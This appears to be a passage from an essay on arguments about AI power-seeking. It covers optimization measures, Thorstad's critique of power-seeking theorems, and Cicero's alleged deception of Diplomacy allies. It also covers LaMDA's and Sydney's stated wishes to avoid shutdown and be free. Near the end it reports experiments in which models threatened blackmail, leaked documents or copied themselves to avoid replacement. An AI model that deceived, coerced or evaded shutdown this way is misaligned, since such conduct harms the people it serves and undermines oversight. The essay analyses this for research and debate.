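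The number of bits does not measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the right setting takes one bit. The timetable took 17 bits, though its worst consequence might be a badly scheduled lesson.

### A chatbot's bits and AlphaZero's

To apply the formula to a chatbot, we have to choose a ranking, and an obvious one puts the conversations that convince the judge at the top. Suppose the chatbot types 500 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27<sup>500</sup> possible strings, or about 2<sup>2,377</sup>. At Shieber's figure of one bit per character for English, only about 2<sup>500</sup> of these read like English. Producing one of them scores nearly 1,900 bits, and convincing the judge scores more because fewer strings would do it.

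This is much higher than the timetable's score, but the bits measure only optimization toward that target. If we rank the same conversations by how much money or computing power the program has afterwards, they all tie, because the program ends each one with what it had before. Every outcome is then at least as preferred as the one achieved, so the score is log<sub>2</sub>(1), or zero.

The 1,900 bits also don't show that the chatbot did the optimizing. Yudkowsky notes that a Toyota Corolla is optimized, because it is a very unusual arrangement of matter that serves people's purposes, but the car itself pursues no goal. Similarly, Weizenbaum did most of the optimizing behind ELIZA's sentences when he wrote the script. Yudkowsky adds that we should call something an optimizer only when we have no better way to describe it. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by saying that it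 wants to. ELIZA's rules predict its replies exactly, so saying that it aims to fool people would add nothing to the explanation.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a much better candidate for an optimizer. Starting from the rules alone, it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat a leading program in each game. Before each move it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. It is an optimizer by any reasonable standard, even though it cannot hold a conversation.

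A chess engine's optimization power in bits depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose it has 35 legal moves in every position, only one of them keeps the win, and the game lasts 40 moves. If it wins, it has picked one sequence out of 35<sup>40</sup>, which is about 205 bits. If we count only a win, a draw and a loss as outcomes, the same win is log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.6 bits.

AlphaZero is not dangerous on either count. Its only actions are moves in a game, and its model of the future contains only positions. That model doesn't include being switched off, so AlphaZero cannot plan to avoid it. Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal, but its model also covers the off switch, other computers and money, and it can act on all of them. Making AlphaZero better at chess would not broaden its model or its actions. Carlsmith's premises also require this breadth, because the system must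 understand what would follow from gaining power over people. Yudkowsky likewise defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

A narrow optimizer can still do terrible damage if people connect it to something important, as in Wiener's example of the missile machine. But its reach comes from the people who connected it, and it would not try to extend or keep that reach.

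### Objections to the measure

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A mediocre planner with a billion dollars may achieve a less likely goal than a brilliant one with no money, and so score higher under the formula. Another commenter replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. That may explain where the optimization came from, but it does not show what the billionaire could do alone.

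The score also doesn't reflect the resources used to reach a result, which is why Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes the word "efficient". A program that draws 125,000 timetables at random and keeps the best will typically score about 17 bits, the same as one that reasons its way to an equally good timetable at the first attempt. A computer that checks all one million timetables will find the best and score 20 bits. But each extra bit doubles the expected number of random attempts, so nobody could reach 1,900 bits by trying strings at random, just as nobody could build Block's lookup table.

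Optimization is harder to measure when we don't know a system's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so we could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. We could do the same for any event. Yudkowsky therefore treats goals as hypotheses that must explain more than it takes to describe them. We use some of the evidence to infer what a system prefers and how capable it is, then check whether this helps us predict the rest. Describing a preference for that coin sequence takes about 30 bits, as many as describing the sequence itself, so the supposed mind explains nothing. In chess, "my opponent is trying to checkmate me" is a short description that helps predict a great many games.

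This answer seems right to me in principle but demanding in practice, since it needs many observations of a system in varied situations.

A five-minute chat supplies very few. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offered the formula as an ideal that rougher judgments could approximate.

Another commenter pointed out a statistical error in inferring an optimizer only from how improbable a result is by chance. The inference also depends on how probable the result would be with an optimizer. A 10-bit result has only a one in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimizer, but if any optimizer in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, the result is evidence that there was no optimizer.

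### Yudkowsky's one-hour test

Yudkowsky once made a prediction that depends on a version of the Turing test, though nothing else in the risk theorists' position discussed so far gives the test much importance. In March 2016 Caplan replied on EconLog to four of Yudkowsky's claims. He accepted the paperclip account of instrumental convergence, rejected the idea that AIs were likely to gain capability very rapidly, and wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability with a time frame.

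Yudkowsky answered in a comment on 30 March that nobody has good knowledge of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, though he seemed to be planning as if it were 8 to 40 years away. As an outcome that could prove him wrong, he said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AGI passed a "real no-holds-barred Turing Test" covering every human capability that an hour's conversation can test, and life as we know it was still going on two years later. He would also be shocked if such a machine appeared at all before the end of the world, because "An AGI needs to be strictly superhuman to pass as human."

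He did not explain that last remark, but his reasoning was probably that a human witness needs only one person's skills, while the machine has to match whatever skill the judge tests and hide any that no human has. The witness in Turing's dialogue, for example, takes half a minute to do a sum and gets it wrong.

This test is very different from the one Eugene Goostman took. In an hour, a determined judge could invent a game, teach the machine the rules and play against it, or ask for an evacuation plan and then announce that the main road had flooded. These tasks test planning, so a pass would be substantial evidence for the capabilities in Carlsmith's first premise. Judges in a five-minute chat mostly make small talk. A high pass rate in those chats does not begin the two-year period in Yudkowsky's prediction, so two uneventful years afterward would not refute him.

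Even the hour-long test would not show what goals the machine had. Yudkowsky's expectation of upheaval also depends on the claims Caplan was disputing, particularly rapid gains in capability. "Life as we know it" could also end without any machine seeking power, for example if cheap machines took over most paid work.

### From useful means to a bid for power

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts that this shows much about what AI systems will do. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that writers often run together. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that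 success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that the extinction argument needs the third claim and that most of the evidence supports only the first.

He gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Other agents with several goals might hold back in the same way, but the paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips, so nothing limits what it will do to get more.

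Some theorists have tried to establish the stronger claims mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which models an agent moving between a finite number of states and collecting a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V* is the most total reward the agent can collect from that state, R is the reward for the state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to do well from now on across its possible goals.

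Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, suppose a robot can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle in either the library or the garden. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them and staying on in four. With 99 places to settle instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one in 100 arrangements. They conjecture from these results that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

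Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem concerns keeping options open, which is far less than disempowering humanity. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who has used decision theory to test instrumental convergence, argues that disempowering people might even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also shows that the counting argument would support an implausible conclusion. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

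Thorstad's remaining objection is that designers do not assign rewards by shuffling them at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could list a hundred other crimes he might commit against her, so that most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Training shapes an AI system's goals, so we need to know which goals it tends to produce.

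That objection seems decisive against reading the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will get the goals right, and training has sometimes got them wrong. Thorstad discusses an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He replies that these are simple systems and small errors, and that nobody has shown the errors growing to the size a catastrophe requires. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes a "wise fool problem", in which many arguments assume a machine wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

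To show that current models are not so foolish, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right moral considerations. But a machine with a hidden goal would have given the same answer, so the conversation has the same weakness as a Turing test. Bostrom's thesis was that an agent could understand such reasons without acting on them. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who predicts a failure of motivation has to argue for it. The behaviour of agents that have tools and a task is better evidence of their motivation than their answers to questions.

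Thorstad may also set the bar too high by requiring that a wide range of agents would go to catastrophic lengths. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Thorstad says that very few people try to seize global power. Very few try to seize a country either, yet some have succeeded. The good behaviour of most AI systems is reassuring only to the extent that they, and the people using them, could stop the exceptions.

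## Cicero, the Diplomacy player

Cicero is a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. The journal Science published the work in November 2022. A Diplomacy player has to negotiate in ordinary language and plan moves, and Meta's researchers gave these jobs to separate parts of the program. We can therefore examine each part separately, or remove one and see how the negotiation and the play change.

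### The game

Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each control one power and move armies and fleets around a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A player who holds 18 supply centers wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone submits orders at the same time.

Diplomacy has no dice, and equal forces block each other. If England orders an army into Belgium and a French army there holds its ground, the attack fails. If Germany orders a neighbouring army to support England's, the attack succeeds. Players therefore need help from their rivals, and no rule obliges anyone to keep a promise.

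### One turn, from plan to message

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia while France deals with Italy. Its next move depends on England's reply.

1. Cicero predicts what the other players will do. A model that learned from human games estimates how likely each set of orders is, given the board and the conversation, and a planning algorithm adjusts the estimates to allow for each player's own interests. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero puts the chance that it will do so at 85%. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90%.
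2. Cicero chooses the orders with the best expected result against those predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation. After the friendly reply it pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. After the hostile one it sends the fleet against Edinburgh. In a third version, England offers to leave the Channel if France also gives up Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.
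3. The chosen orders become half of an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. For the other half, Cicero looks at the orders that player might plausibly give and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intent, the board and the conversation so far. It has 2.7 billion parameters and learned the game's style of talk from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games.
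5. Filters throw out bad candidates. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in live games they rejected about 53% of messages. Another filter drops messages that contradict the intent, and another drops some of those that would damage Cicero's position, for example by telling an enemy where it will attack.

Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays the last orders it chose.

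The algorithm in step 1 assumes that players want a good result but also tend to play as people usually do. Each player's behaviour maximises

U = u − λ × D

Here u is the expected score and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in this case the human pattern. λ sets how much weight the human pattern gets. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the probability of a set of orders is proportional to its probability in the human pattern multiplied by e<sup>u/λ</sup>.

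Suppose that people in England's position attack 20% of the time, and that attacking is worth an extra 0.1 on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. If λ is 0.1, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of about 2.7, and its probability goes from 20% to about 40%. If λ is 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and the probability reaches 97%. Cicero uses a range of values because an opponent could be playing mostly from habit or mostly by calculation.

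### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could not see one another's usernames. Users had been told that the website took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that one of their opponents in these games was a machine.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. Cicero finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) ranks Cicero 10th of all 83 players, and six of the nine people above it had played only once. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games.

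Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero "passed as a human player". No message during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing a machine. After one game, a player said in a chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion went no further.

Nobody asked the players to judge whether Cicero was human, so this was not a Turing test. They had a game to win and several conversations to keep up at once. Cicero sent some messages that contradicted its own plans or earlier remarks, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players didn't notice because they were short of time and because people make similar mistakes.

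Players do somewhat better when they know a computer is playing. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. They told the players beforehand that a computer was playing and asked them to guess who was human. They measured the guesses with the F-score, which combines the share of bots a player catches with the share of accusations that are right, and equals 1 for perfect detection. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of moves to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because about four of each player's six opponents were bots, and someone who accused everybody would have scored around 0.8 if the score treats bots as the thing to detect.

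### Messages with and without a plan

Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the language model to find out what the intents contributed. One received only the conversation, one also received the board, and the full version received the intent as well. Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from each version in 126 situations. The experts belonged to the research team and had picked the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which version had produced each message.

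| What the model saw | Fits the board | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The intents clearly helped, and the full version did best on every measure. But the version given only the conversation, without the plan or the board, still wrote messages that fitted the plan 76% of the time, compared with 93% for the full version. The full version was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to write a message that fitted the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages in an average game, so such small differences would add up, but only for someone who, like the experts and unlike an opponent, could see the plan.

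In another of the paper's illustrations, Cicero plays England, and the researchers give its language model different intents in the same position. In one, England sends an army to Norway and a fleet into the Barents Sea, a hostile move against Russia. In another, England sends the army to Norway and helps France take Belgium. The message to Russia is the same in both cases: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" Russia could not tell from it whether an attack was coming.

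### Evidence from the moves

The planner's contribution was much clearer in the play. Meta ran simulated games with an "imitation agent", a bot that also wrote messages but chose its orders by imitating human players. One Cicero scored 32% against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent scored 4.5% against six Ciceros.

Cicero's score against the imitation agents didn't fall when its messages were generated without intents and the planner still chose its orders. This version scored 35.5%, but it also ran without message filters and so sent more messages. The supplement warns against reading much into this result. The imitation agents had learned that friendly players exchange many messages, so any bot could win them over by sending a lot of messages, almost regardless of their content.

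Wongkamjan and colleagues got a similar result from 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent Cicero's normal messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added about 2.8 supply centers, while the best kind of message added about 0.2 more than the random kind, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bots may be bad at using the messages they receive, so this is weaker evidence about games with people.

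Conversation did affect Cicero's orders. In the league games, the researchers compared the orders it would have given before any negotiation with those it gave afterwards. The number of moves that Cicero and another player successfully coordinated by supporting each other rose from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for human players.

Planning also protected Cicero from manipulation. In one test position, a model that only imitated people predicted with 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium instead, though England had agreed to nothing. After that message, the model gave Belgium an 85% probability, presumably because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Cicero's planner does not have this weakness, because it also works out whether moving to Belgium would benefit England.

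No one could have established from the messages alone that Cicero was planning. The evidence came from its moves and from knowing how the researchers had built it. Its planning was also narrow. Like AlphaZero, Cicero has no model of anything beyond its game. It considered dialogue only for its effect on the current turn's orders, not for how a message might change a relationship over the following years of the game.

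### Whether Cicero deceived its allies

Meta's researchers called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to other players. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputes this using game transcripts. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack. On another occasion, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The charge is now a common example in writing on AI risk, including *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

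Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on Cicero's team, gives a different account in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. He says Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, but when it was about to betray someone, its filters rejected every honest candidate message, so it went silent. Afterwards it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often give the same excuse after a silence. The counts from Wongkamjan and colleagues are inconclusive. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, but an automatic check found that Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did with one another. Only about half of the cases the check flagged were real broken commitments.

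Park and colleagues define deception by its pattern and effects, without requiring beliefs or goals. By that definition, the apology counts if such apologies regularly misled people to Cicero's advantage. But the planner handled only orders, so the apology and the mention of a girlfriend probably came from the language model's imitation of human chat. The North Sea promise is harder to explain that way, because Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. The transcript cannot show whether the attack was in Cicero's plan when it wrote to England, but the intent behind each message would.

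### What Cicero cannot tell us about today's models

Nobody can run the same checks on a typical large language model, because one network produces both the messages and whatever planning there is. It has no separate planner to remove and no explicit intent to compare with its messages. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) prompts a language model to do the strategic planning itself, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any large language model play the full game of Diplomacy without Cicero's specialised parts.

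Cicero shows that fluent negotiation can come from a component that does none of the planning, but not whether a single network plans as it writes. Answering that question requires other evidence, such as tests on planning problems with checkable solutions, where a persuasive answer gets no credit if the plan fails.

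## LaMDA and Bing's Sydney

Meta's researchers could look up what Cicero was planning when it wrote a message, but people who talk to an ordinary chatbot have only its words. In 2022 Google's LaMDA told an engineer that it feared being switched off, and in 2023 Microsoft's Bing told a reporter that it wanted to be free. These statements support the extinction argument only if a chatbot that says it wants something is more likely to have that goal. They looked more relevant to the argument than a passed Turing test because instrumental convergence predicts that a capable agent will want to stay on.

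### Blake Lemoine's interview

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots. Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, began talking to it in autumn 2021 to test whether it would use discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood and decided to press further. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a memo containing an interview he and a colleague had conducted with LaMDA.

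In the best-known passage of that memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), Lemoine asks LaMDA what it is afraid of, and it answers that it has "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine then brings up death himself, asking whether being turned off would be something like that, and LaMDA replies that it would be exactly like death and would scare it a lot. Near the start of the conversation, Lemoine also tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient. When he asks whether that is true, it answers "Absolutely".

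The interview combines nine separate conversations, four from 28 March 2022 and five from 30 March, as Lemoine explains at the end of the memo. He and his colleague cut them for length, reordered some exchanges, and reworded some of their own questions, marking those as edited. They didn't change LaMDA's wording but sometimes joined several replies into one. The note introducing the version Lemoine made public in June mentions the separate sessions and the edited questions, but not the reordering or the joined replies.

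Some of LaMDA's other answers matter more than the editing. It said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, meditated every day, and sometimes went days without talking to anyone and began to feel lonely. A few lines later it said that, unlike humans, it was never separated from others for days. Lemoine had marked the question between these answers as edited, so they may come from different conversations. Last Week in AI's *LaMDA's Sentience is Nonsense* points out that LaMDA computes only when somebody types something, so it could not have spent days alone or sat quietly meditating. It was producing what a person would say about an inner life, whether or not it was true of LaMDA. In the same interview LaMDA said it feared being switched off, and the memo contains no better evidence for that fear than for the meditation.

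Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Post there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". The company put Lemoine on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him on 22 July, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, suggested that AI researchers widely agreed Lemoine was wrong. The linguist Emily Bender said that people had built machines that generate words mindlessly but had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, said such systems model how people express intentions without developing intentions of their own, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher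 who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

These critics were describing the ELIZA effect, and Lemoine's own account of his method fits their description. He told Tiku that he knew a person when he talked to one, and that he reached his conclusion as a priest and only then tried to test it by experiment.

When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it didn't, and that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. He may well have been right, but the same explanation applies to the answers it gave him after he told it that he assumed it was sentient.

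### Two hours with Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of testers a version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot based on an OpenAI model. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours, and it told him its name was really Sydney, the code name Microsoft had used while developing it. The full transcript accompanies his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), so we can follow how the chatbot's stated wishes changed.

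Roose's seventh question was whether there were any rules Bing wished it could change. Bing said no, and that it trusted the Bing team. When he asked it to imagine having one new ability, it chose seeing images and videos. In his fifteenth question he asked what Bing's "shadow self" was like, using Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds their repressed desires. Bing said it might not have one, but perhaps it was the part that wished it could change its rules. Roose then said he could imagine such a self wishing to see images or change its rules, and asked Bing to tap into that feeling and be as unfiltered as possible.

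Bing began its reply by asking Roose to remember that "this is not the real me". It then said that if it had a shadow self, it would be tired of its rules and of being controlled by the Bing team. It would want to be free, independent, powerful and alive, to see images and to change its rules. Bing brought up freedom and power itself, but anyone would expect a frustrated machine in a film to want them. Later it described wanting to engineer a deadly virus and obtain nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. Roose noted that Bing could talk about these things but couldn't do them.

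Sydney's declaration of love is harder to explain as an answer to a leading question. Roose says it came out of nowhere, and Sydney kept returning to it whenever he changed the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and links, then went back to asking for his love. This persistence looks a little like goal-directedness, but Sydney hardly changed its approach when it failed, and mostly repeated that he was unhappily married and really loved it.

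Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why Bing had said these things, but that the conversation's length and range might have contributed. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions.

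On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its answer) per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation between sessions. Within days it raised the limits to six and 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions So The Model Doesn't Get Confused*). Under the first limit, Roose's session would have ended before he asked how Bing felt about its rules. A user could still have asked about a shadow self in the first message, but the model would not have had fifteen earlier exchanges to build on.

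### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer a general explanation for such episodes in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a preprint whose later version appeared in Nature. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, given the text so far. Developers can make a chatbot by putting a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the conversation. The model then continues the text as someone who fits the description would. The user's messages become part of the text and can extend or overwrite the character as the conversation grows.

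The model can draw on a wide range of characters because people wrote the text it learned from. That text includes many stories about rejected lovers and about AI systems that turn on humans to protect themselves. If a conversation starts to resemble one of those stories, the most likely continuation is one that follows the story.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the conversation proceeds, so they think it would be misleading to picture an actor who studies one part and then performs it. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot can play by giving answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever having picked an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then has the chatbot regenerate its answer, it may name a different object that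 fits just as well. On this view, a wish in a transcript may be like that object, produced when the user asks rather than something the model had all along.

They also describe how regenerating a reply many times can help show why a model said something false. A model that is making something up will tend to give very different answers, while one with wrong information stored in it will keep giving the same answer. Detecting deliberate deception would also require comparing the answers given to different people, because a deceiver may be consistent with one person but has to tell different people different things. We could test Sydney's wish in the same way, by regenerating its reply a hundred times and by asking the question in conversations that never mention repression or freedom. If the wish appeared only after such a mention, it would probably come from the conversation and not from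 the model.

Nobody did this with Sydney or LaMDA, as far as the published accounts show, but there are simpler comparisons.

### The opposite wish

Sydney said it was content with its rules at the seventh question and tired of them at the sixteenth, and LaMDA described itself as a person to Lemoine but as a dialogue agent to Tiku. A persona prompt, which tells a language model to write as a particular character, can change the answers even more. In AI Weirdness' *Interview with a squirrel*, the writer Janelle Shane gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a series of introductions and interviewed it as a reporter. Introduced as an AI that was secretly a squirrel, it said it was very happy being one. As a tyrannosaurus it said it loved being feared, and as the Chicago River it said it enjoyed the green dye poured in on St Patrick's Day. Shane accepts that her questions were leading, but argues that interviews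 with "conscious" AIs work the same way, and that GPT-3's training data included plenty of stories about how such an AI is supposed to talk.

To use invented numbers, suppose we ask Roose's sixteenth question of two models, one with a lasting wish for freedom and one without. If the first would make a speech about freedom 90% of the time and the second 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model had such a wish should raise that to about 1.1% after reading the speech. A plea for freedom in reply to a question about rakes would be much stronger evidence. If the first model would do that once in 100 conversations and the second once in 10,000, the ratio is 100 and the 1% becomes about 50%.

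A chatbot's denial that it wants anything is just as weak as evidence, because companies train their chatbots to sound friendly and helpful.

### What imitation might instil

In their role-play account, Shanahan and colleagues write that the underlying model has no goals of its own, but they are discussing a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects their account, and that the distinction between the model and the characters it plays may start to break down. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

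Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, think that learning from human text may be enough to give a model goals. People write to sell, persuade, court or avoid punishment, and their aims shape which words come next. A model may predict those words well by reproducing some of the process that generated them, including the aims. On this argument, a model trained on the writing of millions of people who would rather not die might acquire something like that preference, even though no developer chose it. Partly for this reason, Bengio has proposed building AI that explains and predicts the world without imitating people.

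The argument is weak where it moves from representing an aim to having it. A novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. Similarly, a model that learned about the human wish for coffee wouldn't necessarily try to get coffee for itself, since it might only have learned that people ask for it in the morning. But a novelist has a life and aims apart from the murderer's. If a model has neither, as Shanahan and colleagues believe, then nothing in it can restrain the character it plays, and the character's aims are the only ones that affect what the system does.

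That may be why the two sides agree about the danger. Sydney's wishes were harmless mainly because it could only talk. Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from their account, because if a chatbot can send email, post on social media or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and anyone who sends it money has still lost the money. They think a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person facing a severe threat.

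### The replacement experiments

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models that could act as well as talk. Each handled email at an invented company and could send messages unsupervised. From the emails, the model could learn that the company was about to replace it, and also something compromising about the person responsible. Without being told to, models from Anthropic and several competitors sometimes threatened to reveal the secret unless the replacement was called off, and in another scenario some leaked confidential documents.

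Anthropic also varied the circumstances to see what caused the harmful behaviour. Some models acted harmfully when their company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions, even if nobody was going to replace them. Some did so to avoid replacement, even without a conflict. When neither was present, the behaviour almost disappeared. Telling the models not to act this way made it rarer but did not stop it.

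Such a threat is better evidence of goals than anything LaMDA said. To make it, a model has to notice which fact gives it leverage and use that fact on the person who can cancel the plan, so it is choosing a means to an end. But the scenario was artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. It left the models few other options, and it put the secret and the plan so close together that anyone familiar with thrillers could guess the expected next step. Anthropic also said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

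Anthropic found that one of its Claude models made threats far more often when it had written that the situation seemed real than when it had written that it seemed to be a test. If the models were only playing along with an obvious story, we might expect the reverse. This counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, but not decisively. A model's remarks about what it believes are as unreliable as its remarks about what it wants, and a model playing a character who thinks the danger is real may make more threats because that character is more desperate.

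### Drive or script

In 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* took issue with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he said that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay compares this account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In those transcripts, the prompt instructed the model to promote renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. An email then explained that the company no longer shared that goal and was therefore shutting the model down, and it spelled out how the model might copy itself.

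The essay makes a good case that this test did not reveal a spontaneous wish to survive. When asked, Hinton said he had relied on Anthropic's published account of Claude 4, so the essay may have been checking a different test from the one he had in mind. He also appealed to instrumental convergence, which does not require a spontaneous wish. If that argument is right, the essay gains little by showing that the goal came from the prompt, because people will always give these systems goals. The email's explanation of how to escape weakens Hinton's claim more, because it left the model little to work out for itself.

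Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answers Hinton with an everyday example. If she asks you for a cup of coffee, you do not start accumulating the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop you. She thinks the belief that intelligent systems would behave this way comes from a mistaken view of intelligence. Her example is a good argument against unlimited power-seeking, but a weaker one against the Anthropic results, in which models went no further than a threat or a leak, because many people who would never seize power have lied to keep a job.

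The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raises a more basic objection. A living cell has a stake in what it does because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. He thinks a machine would need a similarly precarious body to care about its survival, and what a language model writes has no effect on whether the model continues to exist. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Carlsmith's premises concern only what a system does.

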